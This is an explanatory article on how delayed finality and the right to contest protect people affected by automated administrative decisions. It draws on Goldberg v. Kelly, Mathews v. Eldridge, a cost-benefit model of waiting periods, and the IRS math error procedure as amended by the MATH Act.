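# Delayed finality and mandatory contestability for automated decisions

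## What delayed finality and contestability mean

Delayed finality and contestability are two safeguards for people affected by automated decisions. An automated decision is one about a person or a transaction that software makes, or that a person makes while in practice following the software's output. Welfare agencies end benefits this way, banks stop payments and platforms remove posts. An adverse decision takes away, refuses or burdens something the affected person has or has asked for. Delayed finality is a rule that a decision takes effect, or becomes irreversible, only after a set time. Contestability is the practical ability to obtain a review that can change the decision, and it requires notice, reasons, a reviewer and a remedy.

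The definition of an automated decision includes decisions that people help make, because this kind of human involvement guarantees little. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron recounts how benefits software in Colorado, California and Texas produced vast numbers of wrong decisions in the mid-2000s, even though caseworkers checked and signed off the results. She blames automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Human intervention, by contrast, is a review by a person after the automated decision, at the affected person's request. European data protection law gives people a right to it in some cases.

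### A benefit termination, date by date

An automated decision passes through five points. The software produces an output, and the agency or company sends notice of it. A challenge window opens, during which the affected person or another entitled party may dispute the decision. The decision takes effect, and at some date it becomes final, after which nobody can undo it through an ordinary challenge. The output always comes first, but designers can choose when the other four occur.

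Citron describes a 2007 class action over CalWIN, California's benefits software. According to the plaintiffs, CalWIN cancelled Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, for more than five thousand people because they had not renewed annually. No federal or state law required them to do so. Suppose one of them is a woman who takes daily medication, the software produces its output about her on 1 March, and the rules allow thirty days for a challenge.

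If an agency cancels a patient's health coverage on 1 March without sending a letter, she learns of it at the pharmacy counter. She may still have a right to challenge the cancellation, but until the challenge is decided she pays for her drugs herself or goes without. A letter sent the same day helps a little, since she at least knows whom to call. If the agency also promises to restore her coverage from 1 March if she wins, the cancellation has provisional effect, meaning the agency carries it out at once and undoes it after a successful challenge. That covers her pharmacy bills but does nothing about any doses she skipped.

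Now move the effect to 31 March. She has a month of coverage in which to phone, find her papers and object. But if she objects on 20 March and the reviewer needs until June, her coverage still lapses at the end of the month, unless the challenge has suspensive effect, the rule that a challenge stops the agency from carrying out the decision until the reviewer has ruled. (For some American welfare benefits the constitution requires a hearing before termination, a rule that goes back to *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970.)

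A late letter can undermine all of this, because if it arrives on 29 March, she has two days left instead of thirty. Early finality can undermine it too. If she misses the deadline and her case becomes final on 31 March, she cannot use the ordinary route even if a lawsuit shows a year later that the renewal rule was baseless. Software errors often surface late. Colorado took two years to remove a coded rule that wrongly denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer, even though newspapers had reported the problem. A window just long enough for one person's paperwork is too short to catch errors of this kind.

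The cost of a waiting period also depends on when the software produces its output. If an agency runs its eligibility check in January for coverage due to end in March, the wait adds almost no cost. If it runs the check in March and then waits a month, it pays an extra month of benefits to everyone the software correctly found ineligible.

### Delay without challenge, and challenge without delay

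Many engineered delays give nobody a right to object. The stock exchange IEX sends every order through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds and reduces the fastest traders' advantage. An iPhone makes its user wait after a wrong passcode, and wait longer after each further mistake. Ohm and Frankle's *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018) collects such cases and argues that in each case the designer has both a basic technical problem, such as running a market, and a harder problem that resists quantification, such as running a fair one. The delay looks wasteful only if the basic problem is considered alone.

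Ohm and Frankle want regulators to adopt the technique of deliberate delay. For example, a mandatory one-hour delay on face-recognition results might stop a predator in a playground from looking up a child's name in time to use it. They call this putting the "server on Mars". Its advantage is that regulators can adjust the delay, shortening it by moving the imagined server to the Moon (1.3 seconds) or lengthening it by moving the server to Neptune (eight hours). Ohm and Frankle acknowledge that the idea is no panacea.

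As a safeguard against adverse decisions, it is weak because it treats speed as the source of the harm. That is true for a trader whose advantage lasts microseconds. But a wrong entry about somebody's income is just as wrong after thirty days, and if nobody may challenge it, the delay only postpones the damage. The tuning also presupposes agreement on what to measure, and high-frequency traders maintain that IEX is the unfair party. Still, a delay alone can help. The woman in California could use a month's warning to look for other insurance, and the agency might catch its own mistake.

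Governments often do the opposite and let people challenge a decision only after it has harmed them. The Federal Parent Locator Service, an American data-matching system that finds parents who owe child support, has confused people who share a name. Citron reports that some of them received no notice before the state took money from their wages and damaged their credit. In one case the system attached a $206,000 debt to the wrong man, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince the district attorney's office of the mistake. People wrongly matched to the "No Fly" list of suspected terrorists could also file for redress. An Army major who shared a name with a convicted man did so repeatedly, but officials still pulled him aside more than fifteen times. Unless the decision's effect is delayed, the person has to fight it while already living with its consequences, which may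 include having no money for a lawyer.

### Contestability, explanation and recourse

*Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop of officials, technologists and advocates, defines contestability as the ability to challenge a decision effectively, and states that this takes more than transparency or explanation. People often treat contestability as a matter of explaining the software, but a person can understand why a decision came out as it did and still have nobody to hear her challenge. She can also win a challenge without knowing how the software works, for example by showing that the agency had somebody else's payslip on file.

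Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better result next time. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. An applicant who then finds a better-paid job and reapplies is using recourse. One who already earned that much, but whose income the lender recorded wrongly, has grounds to contest the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe recourse as cooperative, since the applicant accepts the refusal as sound and seeks a better decision in future. They describe contestation as an adversarial challenge to a past decision, in which the institution may have reasons to hide its errors.

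Recourse and a challenge therefore require different information. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hiring model would have accepted a candidate named Kenji if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. The fact about experience is useful for recourse, and the fact about race is useful for a challenge. An employer that must supply only one explanation will presumably choose the one about experience. Requiring every explanation is also difficult, because a full check has to cover combinations of characteristics. A model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. The number of combinations to test rises from three with two forbidden characteristics to 1,023 with ten.

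Huang and Grote also distinguish the evidence that should trigger a review from the evidence that should overturn the decision, and they require only the first for a decision to be contestable. That seems right for a layperson with a letter and a deadline. But somebody must meet the higher standard before a decision is overturned, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) works out what that would take.

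In their model, a lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot know in advance who will, so it picks a threshold τ and aims to approve anyone whose probability of repayment p, given the true facts about them, exceeds τ. But it has only an estimate of p, which a predictive model computes from the facts on file. An applicant can therefore be wrongly rejected in two ways. She may be someone who would have repaid although her features suggested otherwise, or her true p may exceed τ while the estimate falls below it.

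Standard explanation tools provide weak evidence for either claim. For example, a tool might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chance of approval. That result is absurd and suggests that the model is wrong about some cases like hers, but it does not show that the model was wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better grounds for reversal: other equally well-supported models disagree about her, the lender has a fact wrong, or the lender ignored a further fact that would have outweighed the rest.

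All three hold the decision-maker to its own standards. That is a sensible way to negotiate with a bank, but it would not have helped the woman in California, because her file was accurate and the software correctly applied a rule that had no basis in law. Landau and colleagues include this among the errors that people must be able to challenge, along with bad training data, wrong personal data, staff misreading a recommendation, and the mistakes that any probabilistic tool will sometimes make. They add that a person must be free to argue from the legal standard itself, including on factors that the software never considered.

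### What speed changes

Human officials also make bad decisions, and the case for review is far older than computers. Automation strengthens that case partly because automated decisions are made so quickly. In *Decision Time*, the philosopher Daniel Susser (2022) argues that the pace of a decision is a design choice with moral consequences. He breaks pace into four parts: how long the judgment takes, when it comes relative to the conduct being judged, how often it recurs, and how the people being judged experience it.

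Susser's best example of the first is a message that reads like a death threat, until later posts show that the recipient was a friend who had lured the sender to a surprise party. A filter that decides the instant someone clicks "post" cannot consider those later posts. Delay improves accuracy in this case even if nobody files a challenge, though Susser grants that friends may never put the missing context in writing. Timing matters because fast software lets institutions block conduct in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and he worries that blocking will become the default without anyone having chosen it. Frequency matters because constant re-scoring leaves people less time to notice and correct a misstep. Credit scores, for example, once changed roughly monthly and now change continually.

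Susser argues that automation can move deliberation to the end of a process instead of removing it, which bears on the cost of both safeguards. Social media companies automated moderation to save labour, but the software made many mistakes. Users demanded a right to contest them, and the companies had to build slow, expensive appeals. On this view, when an agency complains about the cost of appeals, that cost may result from its own quick decisions.

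He also observes that some people already get a delay. Facebook gave politicians and celebrities an extra layer of human review, called XCheck, before removing their posts, but removed ordinary users' posts immediately. Some car lenders install devices that disable a vehicle as soon as the borrower misses a payment. They use these devices mainly on borrowers with poor credit, while other borrowers get time to catch up.

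The paper does not give a rule for when to slow down, or by how much. Susser says that speed is not always bad, and his example of a criminal defendant's right to a speedy trial shows that waiting can itself be the harm. Waiting can also harm someone who is due a first benefit payment. Susser writes that he "can only speculate" about how fast decisions feel to the people who receive them.

### One mistake in thousands of files

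If a caseworker misreads a rule, the mistake affects only her own cases, but a programmer's mistake affects every caseworker's. The Colorado Benefits Management System decided eligibility for Medicaid, food stamps and other aid. The state piloted it in a few counties for twenty days before the launch. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the system, and by Citron's account it made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year later, against a national rate of 5.5%.

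Citron mainly argues that such systems escape two kinds of procedural protection. American law gives a person notice and a hearing when an agency decides her individual case, and gives the public a chance to comment when an agency makes a general rule. Software that misstates a rule and then applies it is both making a rule and deciding cases, but without either protection. Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman who has lost her flat, stayed two weeks with her sister and now sleeps on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could raise her food stamps. The system, which has the caseworker answer questions including whether she is a "beggar", concludes that she is not homeless. The caseworker may have entered the stay with the sister wrongly, or the coded rule may be wrong. Nobody could tell her which, because the Colorado system kept no audit trail, a record of the facts and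 rules behind each result.

A hearing could settle the matter if an expert examined the code in detail, but courts would probably refuse to order that. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they weigh the value of extra procedure against its cost, and they tend to do so one case at a time. Citron objects that this counts the whole cost and almost none of the benefit, because correcting a rule fixes it for every later file at practically no extra expense. Courts should instead compare the cost with the total benefit to everyone affected. Suppose, for illustration, that the expert costs $50,000 and the correction is worth $500 to each person. The cost is then a hundred times the benefit to a single claimant, but it equals the total benefit once a hundred people are affected.

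For the same reason, a challenge is useful beyond the challenger's own case. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor the volume and nature of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw in the system. That works only if someone reads the challenges together, because an office that corrects each file separately can keep applying a bad rule for years.

Citron would therefore require audit trails, public source code, and software test cases written by independent policy experts before launch and after every change in policy. Hearing officers would receive training about automation bias and would have to explain in writing how far they relied on the computer. People would still make decisions that call for discretion. Citron also argues that agencies cannot excuse failing to hold a hearing before the harm by calling a bug unforeseeable, because programming mistakes are common.

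Citron's account of the problem is better supported than her remedies. Colorado was, as she says, a worst case, and she points to no benefits agency that adopted all the remedies and made fewer errors as a result. Her evidence on automation bias comes largely from research on aircrews and other operators of automated equipment, though it plausibly applies to hearing officers too. The remedies are also best suited to software with rules a person can read. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extend the argument to predictive scores. They want regulators to be able to test scoring systems and individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge adverse decisions. But a model that has learned from data may contain no line of code that shows why it refused a loan, and a complete log of its calculations would give the applicant very little basis for a challenge.

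## Deciding which decisions should wait

A waiting period delays correct decisions as well as wrong ones, so an agency has to choose where to use it. American courts have argued about that choice for more than fifty years, because the Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without "due process of law". The two leading cases were brought by people whose benefits stopped before they had a hearing, first a group who won and later a man who lost.

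### Welfare and disability benefits

The Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) began when twenty New York City residents sued officials who had stopped their welfare payments or were about to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, although he maintained that he did not use drugs. After they sued, the city adopted a new procedure. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first discussed those doubts with the recipient. If a supervisor shared them, the city sent the recipient a letter giving its reasons and allowing seven days to ask for a review by a higher official. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not speak to him. If the official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once. Recipients could get a full hearing only afterwards, and those who won received the payments they had missed.

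The Court ruled that welfare recipients must have an in-person hearing before their payments stop. Welfare pays for food, housing and medical care, so stopping it during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone struggling to find their next meal also has little time to fight the decision. The city's lawyers replied that most recipients don't challenge a termination, so stopping payments immediately saves money and reduces the number of hearings. The Court accepted that earlier hearings would cost more and that the city would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. It thought prompt hearings and better use of staff would keep the cost down.

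In his dissent in Goldberg v. Kelly (reprinted by FindLaw), Justice Hugo Black wrote that he knew of no other situation in which the law made an alleged debtor keep paying someone who could never return the money. He predicted that welfare recipients would next demand full court review before any termination, and that the ruling would hurt the poor. He had a point about incentives, since an agency that cannot stop payments quickly has a reason to start them more slowly.

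The second case began in 1972, when a state agency reviewed the disability benefits of George Eldridge, who had received them since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. The agency sent him a questionnaire and obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then wrote to him that he seemed to have recovered, gave its reasons, and invited further evidence. Eldridge answered that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. His benefits ended that July. He could have asked for reconsideration and then a hearing, but he sued instead, relying on *Goldberg*. Two lower courts agreed with him.

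In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the Supreme Court that courts should generally consider three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, along with the probable value of any extra safeguard; and the government's interest, including the money and work the safeguard would require.

On the first factor, Powell reasoned that welfare went only to people on the margin of subsistence, whereas a disabled worker might have savings, a spouse's wages or a private pension, and could apply for food stamps if those ran out. On the second, he reasoned that a hearing in person would catch fewer extra mistakes in disability cases, which depended mainly on medical reports and X-rays. Welfare cases often depended on whether officials believed somebody, which is hard to judge on paper, and many recipients could not write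 well or pay for help. On the third, he expected most people to demand a hearing if their benefits continued until they had one, and he warned that the expense might come "out of the pockets of the deserving". People who won their appeals received back pay in both programmes, so back pay does not explain the different rulings.

*Mathews* is narrower than it sounds. Before his benefits ended, Eldridge had the agency's reasons, a summary of its evidence and a chance to answer in writing, and Powell relied on all of this. The ruling therefore gives little support to an agency that cancels somebody's health coverage without sending a letter. *Mathews* still governs, and Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) describe it in *The New Due Process* as the all-purpose American test of fair procedure. Garrett reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Procedural Due Process* that judges have also begun to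 enforce due process rights against automated decisions.

### Dignity and hidden hardship

Justice William Brennan, who had written the *Goldberg* opinion, dissented in *Mathews*. He called it speculation to assume that a disabled worker would suffer only a limited loss. After Eldridge's benefits stopped, lenders foreclosed on his home, creditors repossessed the furniture, and he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

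Powell knew that the hardship could be serious. A person wrongly cut off had to wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing. One of his footnotes cited 1965 figures showing that the median family of a disabled worker had $940 in cash and other liquid assets, about four months of the median family income in the same survey. He answered that procedures must suit most cases, not the rare exceptions. A programme paying millions of people does need general rules, but his own figures suggest that families unable to last a year without benefits were common.

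A different criticism concerns dignity. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw objects that the test concentrates on technique and neglects the values that due process is supposed to serve. He argues that people who have no part in a decision about themselves lose some self-respect, even if the decision is right. Other critics, including Edward Rubin, complain that the three factors have no common unit in which to weigh them.

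Lawson, Ferguson and Montero reply in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood!* that the critics mistake an outline for an algorithm. Powell took the three factors from the government's brief, which stressed accuracy because the government expected to win on it. The union federation supporting Eldridge accepted the same list. On this reading, the factors give lawyers a shared vocabulary for arguing about fairness, and lawyers can still argue about dignity as well. This is convincing as history but less reassuring in practice. The framework lets people raise dignity but doesn't require them to, so they can forget it, and Lawson and colleagues themselves recount that the Court was treating the list as a decision procedure by 1981.

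### Turning the test into a formula

The same caution applies to any formula built on *Mathews*. But a designer who writes one down has to state her estimates, and other people can then dispute them. A simple version compares a wait with no wait for a given class of adverse decisions:

**Net benefit per decision = p·r·L − (1 − p)·d·w − q·k**

Here p is the share of decisions that are wrong, r is the share of wrong decisions that somebody stops within the challenge window, and L is the loss avoided by stopping one before it takes effect. The second term is the cost of delaying correct decisions, where d is the daily cost of holding one back and w is the number of days it is held. In the third term, q is the take-up rate, the share of decisions that people challenge, and k is the cost of a review.

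L corresponds to the first *Mathews* factor, p and r to the second, and the remaining quantities to the third. Powell argued, in effect, that both L and r were lower for disability benefits than for welfare.

In an illustrative case, an agency waits ten days before stopping a payment. Each day of delay to a correct decision costs $10, and preventing a wrong one saves the recipient $2,000. The waiting period catches 38% of the errors, 12% of people challenge the decision, and each review costs $300.

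| Share of decisions that are wrong | Losses avoided | Cost of delaying correct decisions | Cost of reviews | Net benefit per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $38 | $95 | $36 | −$93 |
| 10% | $76 | $90 | $36 | −$50 |
| 20% | $152 | $80 | $36 | +$36 |
| 25% | $190 | $75 | $36 | +$79 |

The wait breaks even where p = (d·w + q·k) / (r·L + d·w), which is 136/860, or about 15.8%. That threshold moves a long way with the stakes. If a wrong decision costs the recipient $20,000, a wait pays for itself once 1.8% of decisions are wrong. If the agency runs its checks early enough that waiting costs nothing, the threshold in the original example falls to 4.7%. (The best length for the window is a separate question, since r rises with w as well as the cost.)

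An agency should sort its decisions by the kind of evidence behind them before asking which should wait, because averages across a whole programme can be misleading. Suppose half of the agency's terminations come from a reliable match against death records, with 5% wrong, and half from a poor match of income data, with 25% wrong. Overall, 15% are wrong, and making every termination wait loses an average of $7 per decision. Making only the income-based terminations wait gains an average of $79 on each of them.

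The inputs also depend on each other. If Powell was right that continued payments would lead most people to demand a hearing, take-up might be 60%. The threshold would then rise to about 33%, unless the extra challenges also caught more errors. But k should count only the reviews that the wait adds, because many people would have challenged the decision after it took effect, and the agency is just paying for their reviews sooner.

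The most troublesome input is r. Marcus and colleagues find that people in American debt, eviction and child-support cases mostly have a formal chance to be heard, but millions lack the capacity to use it. *Adaptable Due Process* (Parkin, 2012) describes similar pressures on welfare recipients since the 1990s. Work requirements mean that attending a hearing can put a job at risk, there is less money for legal aid, and automated eligibility decisions are hard to challenge. Suppose that, for these reasons, only 3% of people in the example challenge their decisions and the window catches only 10% of errors. With 20% of decisions wrong, the wait loses $49 per decision instead of gaining $36.

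If r is low, the agency should first ask why people are not challenging. If it simply treated that result as a reason to abolish the wait, worse letters would strengthen its case for acting immediately. Parkin concludes that changes like these may require courts to weigh the *Mathews* factors again.

It also matters who supplies the numbers. According to *Deference and Due Process*, American agencies now do most of the *Mathews* balancing themselves, and courts often defer to them. The article defends this practice and argues that judges should ask only whether the agency rationally justified its procedure. Agencies know their own costs better than judges do. But the agency bears the expense of waiting while other people suffer most of the errors, so it has a motive to underestimate p, and a court that checks only for rationality is unlikely to notice.

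### Losses that money cannot repair

The formula counts a lost dollar the same no matter who loses it. Ten dollars a day paid to someone who is no longer eligible is a cost to the agency but a gain to the recipient, so much of the "cost" of waiting is a transfer. Powell would answer that the programme's budget is limited, so other recipients will pay for the transfer. Whether they do depends on how the legislature sets the budget, and he offers no evidence that this happens. In either case, a small loss spread over all taxpayers or recipients seems easier to justify than taking the same sum from one household by mistake.

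An average L also hides how losses are distributed within the group. The average is $2,000 if a hundred people each lose that amount, but also if ninety-five lose $100 each and five lose their homes, at $38,100 each. Brennan's complaint about Eldridge's furniture is partly about this. The per-decision arithmetic also ignores the people whom a corrected rule protects later, which was Citron's objection to judging one case at a time.

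Money cannot adequately compensate for some errors. Back pay can cover a missed rent payment, but it will not restore a tenancy after the landlord has relet the flat. Designers should therefore consider reversibility separately, before they calculate anything. If the agency could easily and completely put the person back where she was after a wrong decision, acting at once and providing a good repair afterwards may be enough. If it could not, the decision should usually wait, even if the formula gives a negative number.

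Reversibility depends on the person as well as the decision. A month without benefits inconveniences someone with savings but may lead to eviction for someone without them. The agency often cannot tell whether a person has savings, and eligibility software may have no data on this. Powell dealt with this uncertainty by assuming the typical case. When the worst plausible outcome is a lost home or a missed treatment, assuming the person has no savings is safer, because the agency loses only a few weeks of payments if it is wrong.

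### When waiting is the mistake

The same test shows when a decision should not wait, because sometimes the delay itself causes irreversible harm. The simplest case is a favourable decision, such as an award of benefits, which should take effect immediately because the recipient may go hungry until it does. If the award is wrong, the agency can stop paying later, although an attempt to reclaim the money is a new adverse decision and needs its own safeguards. (The disability rules in *Mathews* restricted such recovery from people who were not at fault.) Designers also have to check whether a decision that favours one party harms another, as an order allowing a landlord to evict a tenant does.

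Delaying a refusal does little to help someone applying for a benefit for the first time. She has no existing payments to keep during the delay, and she may only have to wait longer to challenge the refusal. She needs a fast review or temporary help.

In an emergency, the public bears the harm from waiting. In a footnote to *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court listed earlier cases in which officials could act first and hold a hearing later, such as when they seized food unfit for people to eat and a mislabelled vitamin product. If officials destroy good meat by mistake, the government can compensate the merchant, but it cannot undo a death from bad meat. Such harms make the daily cost d in the formula very large. Even with 20% of decisions wrong, the ten-day wait in the example stops paying for itself once d passes $14.50, and the expected harm from selling contaminated food for a day is far higher.

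A threat to one other person can justify the same treatment. Suppose a licensing agency learns that a bus driver's eyesight has failed. The driver has a strong interest in his wages, but the agency can repay them later, while it could not undo an injury to one of his passengers.

Advance notice can also defeat a decision when the assets at stake can be moved. If a bank warns an account holder that it will freeze suspected fraud proceeds in ten days, a thief will move the money on the first day. A freeze without warning is reasonable here because the bank can lift it, but may never recover money that has left. However, honest customers will sometimes be unable to pay their rent during the freeze. The same reasoning also supports closing the whole account much less strongly than it supports stopping one suspicious transfer.

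### Keeping the exceptions narrow

The *Goldberg* footnote quotes a lower court's general principle that officials may act summarily when harm to the public threatens and they can reasonably regard the private interest as less important. This principle is easy to apply to rotten food, but the footnote also cites much less urgent cases, such as the disqualification of a government contractor and the suspension of a company's exemption from stock-registration rules. It also cites a public employee's summary dismissal, which the Court had allowed because the government was managing its own military affairs. Even if all of these cases were rightly decided, the list is worrying because a principle that covers them all can cover many others.

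The most tempting way to extend the public emergency exception is to include losses of public money. Every payment to an ineligible person harms taxpayers a little, so every benefit termination would then qualify and the rule would protect nobody. The lower court in *Goldberg* refused to treat protecting tax revenue as an overriding reason, and the Supreme Court agreed, but the rule later narrowed anyway. In 1976 Powell described *Goldberg* as the only case in which the Court had required a full evidentiary hearing before a temporary loss. He said the "ordinary principle" was that something less is enough.

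Exceptions can make a rule meaningless faster when software applies them than when judges do. Suppose an agency waits before stopping payments unless its system flags suspected fraud. Of 10,000 people facing termination, 100 have committed fraud. The system flags 90 of them, along with 495 (5%) of the 9,900 who have not. About 85% of the people who lose the waiting period are therefore innocent of fraud. The agency can flag even more people by lowering the threshold whenever its budget is tight, without changing the rule's wording. If the same output triggers both the termination and the exception, nobody gets a waiting period.

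Two older cases that Powell surveyed suggest a remedy. Before a state revokes a driver's licence over an accident, it must hold a hearing on whether there is probable cause to think the driver was at fault, but it can decide full liability later. And when a private party asks a court to seize disputed goods, approval by a clerk who has heard only that party is not enough. An agency could apply similar checks to its own exceptions. Before skipping the wait, an official would have to find and record specific evidence, beyond the software's score, that delay would endanger somebody or let the assets disappear. The suspension of benefits or the freeze would lapse unless a reviewer confirmed it within a few days.

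## Choosing what happens while the window is open

An agency that gives people time to challenge a decision must also decide who has the money, the benefit or the job in the meantime. Suppose tax software calculates that a woman owes another $2,000, and she disagrees.

The most protective design leaves things as they were. She gets a letter and keeps her $2,000 until the deadline to object or, if she objects in time, until a reviewer rules. A mistake by the software then means some lost time and worry for her. If the software was right, the tax authority has waited for money it was owed, and she may have spent it before the authority wins.

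With provisional effect, the authority takes the $2,000 at once or subtracts it from her refund. Now she is the one who waits, and she gets the money back only if she wins a timely challenge.

Under the harshest design, she has to pay first, then claim the money back, and then perhaps sue for it. She bears the costs of the error, the delay and starting a case, and the authority has little reason to hurry.

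| Design | Who has the money during the dispute | Who bears a wrong decision | Who bears a slow review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old state continues | The person | Mostly nobody, if she objects in time | Mostly the agency |
| Provisional effect | The agency | The person, until the agency reverses it | The person |
| Remedy only later | The agency | The person, perhaps permanently | The person |

Under each of these designs, a person who never answers the letter normally loses. American income tax law uses all of them, sometimes for the same return.

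### Disputing a tax before the government can collect it

The U.S. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can collect a tax only after assessing it, meaning formally recording the amount as owed. Before assessing extra tax, it must ordinarily send the taxpayer a notice of deficiency. She then has 90 days, or 150 if the notice goes abroad, to petition the U.S. Tax Court without paying first, according to the *2025 Purple Book* of the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent organisation within the IRS. If she petitions in time, the IRS generally may not assess or collect the tax while the case is pending (U.S. Tax Court, 2021).

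If a taxpayer petitions and loses, the IRS charges her interest on the tax from the date the return was due. This shifts part of the cost of delay back to her and makes a hopeless petition less attractive.

Relatively few people go to court. The Tax Court receives between 23,000 and 26,000 petitions in a typical year. Long ago, about 3% of the people who received a notice allowing them to petition did so, according to a recollection on Procedurally Taxing, a blog on tax procedure. Most of the notices may have been right, or many recipients may not have understood them, and the percentage doesn't show which. Trials are rarer still. Of the 23,280 cases the court closed in fiscal year 2024, all but 185 ended in a settlement or default, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Most Litigated Issues* (2024). The right to a court hearing therefore costs much less to provide than it might seem,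 although some of the people who defaulted may have given up.

An automated process can include this kind of wait. The IRS's Automated Underreporter Program compares tax returns with what employers, banks and others have reported about the same taxpayers. If the figures differ, the IRS contacts the taxpayer, and it assesses tax only on discrepancies that remain unresolved. It closed 987,460 such cases in fiscal year 2025 and assessed $5.9 billion, according to its *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. That averages about $6,000 per case, which is enough to justify some delay for both the IRS and the taxpayer.

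### The "math error" exception

Congress lets the IRS skip the notice of deficiency for 22 categories of "mathematical or clerical errors", such as adding up a column wrongly or miscopying a number from another form. For these errors, the IRS changes the return, assesses the tax immediately and sends the taxpayer a math error notice. She has 60 days to request an abatement, which cancels the assessment.

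If she asks in time, the IRS must cancel it. According to NSTP, an association of tax professionals, she does not have to prove the notice was wrong, although doing so may spare her a second dispute. If the IRS still wants the money, it has to send a notice of deficiency, and she can then go to the Tax Court before paying. Her objection alone therefore moves the dispute into the more protective procedure. Under ordinary provisional effect, she would have to win before the agency gave anything back.

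If she misses the 60-day deadline, the assessment becomes final and she loses the right to go to the Tax Court before paying. The math error route is therefore generous only to people who answer. Under the deficiency route, silence also counts as agreement, but people get a month longer to respond, and the IRS sends the notices by certified or registered mail, which the law does not require for math error notices.

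NSTP adds that the IRS may not collect the assessed amount during the 60 days. That protects someone who has a bill to pay. But *A Flashlight in the Black Box of Tax* (Peters, 2026) points out that many math error notices reduce refundable credits, which the government pays out even to people who owe no tax. Such a change often means a smaller refund rather than a debt, so a ban on collection doesn't help a parent who was counting on that refund.

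The IRS sent about 1.44 million math error notices in fiscal year 2025: 951,789 about returns for 2024 and 488,539 about earlier years. Roughly half the errors on the 2024 returns concerned the amount of income or the calculation of tax. Another 9.9% concerned the Child Tax Credit and 6.5% the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements low wages. Many of these decisions involve more than arithmetic, because the IRS also counts failures to meet eligibility requirements and claims without enough supporting evidence as math errors.

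Peters argues that low-income taxpayers receive a disproportionate number of the notices because so many concern these two credits. The IRS figures do not establish this, since they classify errors by type, not by the taxpayer's income. Peters also gives $200,000 as the income limit for the Child Tax Credit, well above what most people would call low. Her other point, that poorer taxpayers have less time and help to respond, is more persuasive.

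Obvious slips, such as errors in addition, should have a simpler route than review by a judge. If just 2% of the people who received math error notices in 2025 had gone to the Tax Court, they would have filed about 28,800 petitions, more than the court normally gets from everyone.

The danger is that the category grows. The Treasury has repeatedly asked Congress for power to add what it calls "correctable errors", including cases where a return conflicts with a government database or with a private one that the Treasury selects. This could move disputes about the quality of somebody else's records into a procedure designed for sums. The Taxpayer Advocate Service opposes the idea and wants Congress to keep control of the list. It would let the IRS use the shortcut for a clerical error only if:

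- the return conflicts with reliable government data;
- the notice clearly describes the conflict and how to contest it;
- the IRS has already searched its own records for an explanation;
- nobody needs to evaluate documents to settle the matter.

It would also require the Treasury to publish an evaluation of any new data before the IRS relied on it. These limits are sensible because they confine immediate assessment to decisions that are likely to be right and easy to check. In its January 2026 annual report, the Taxpayer Advocate Service again recommended limiting math error authority to clear-cut categories.

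### What the MATH Act requires

The right to cancel a decision by objecting is of little use to people who don't know they have it. Until recently, the law required a math error notice to describe and explain the alleged error, but not to mention the 60-day deadline for objecting. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reports that in 2021 the IRS left the deadline out of more than five million notices. The notices were still valid. The IRS later sent letters explaining the deadline, but these left many people unsure whether they needed to do anything. Other notices listed several possible errors without identifying which one applied.

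Congress responded with the Internal Revenue Service Math and Taxpayer Help Act, or MATH Act. According to the official text, *Public Law 119–39* (2025), the President approved it on 25 November 2025 and it applies to notices sent more than twelve months after that, so its requirements have only just come into force. Some summaries, including Greenberg Traurig's *IRS Math and Taxpayer Help Act Aims to Modernize IRS Error Notices* (2025), give 1 December for both the signature and the start.

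A notice must now describe the error in plain language, including its type, the section of the tax code and the exact line of the return. It must itemize the resulting changes, including those to income, deductions, credits and the final refund or debt. The first page must show the deadline for requesting an abatement, in bold 14-point type beside the taxpayer's address. A list of possible errors no longer counts as an explanation, but if the IRS found several errors, it must list them.

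The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025) illustrates the difference. An old notice might have told a taxpayer there was an error in her Recovery Rebate Credit, a pandemic payment claimed through the tax return. A new one would have to tell her that the IRS changed line 30 because its records show she had already received the full amount, which she can check against her bank statements.

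The Act also makes objecting easier. The IRS had until late May 2026 to let people request an abatement in writing, electronically, by telephone or in person. When it cancels an assessment, it must send a second notice explaining the changes.

By May 2027 the IRS must also start sending a statistically significant share of the notices by certified or registered mail and report to Congress on how many people respond and how much tax the IRS cancels. This could show how many taxpayers now lose because a letter went astray or looked unimportant. But the Act does not require the IRS to choose the recipients at random. If it sends certified letters only about large sums or particular errors, it will be hard to tell whether the type of mail affected the results.

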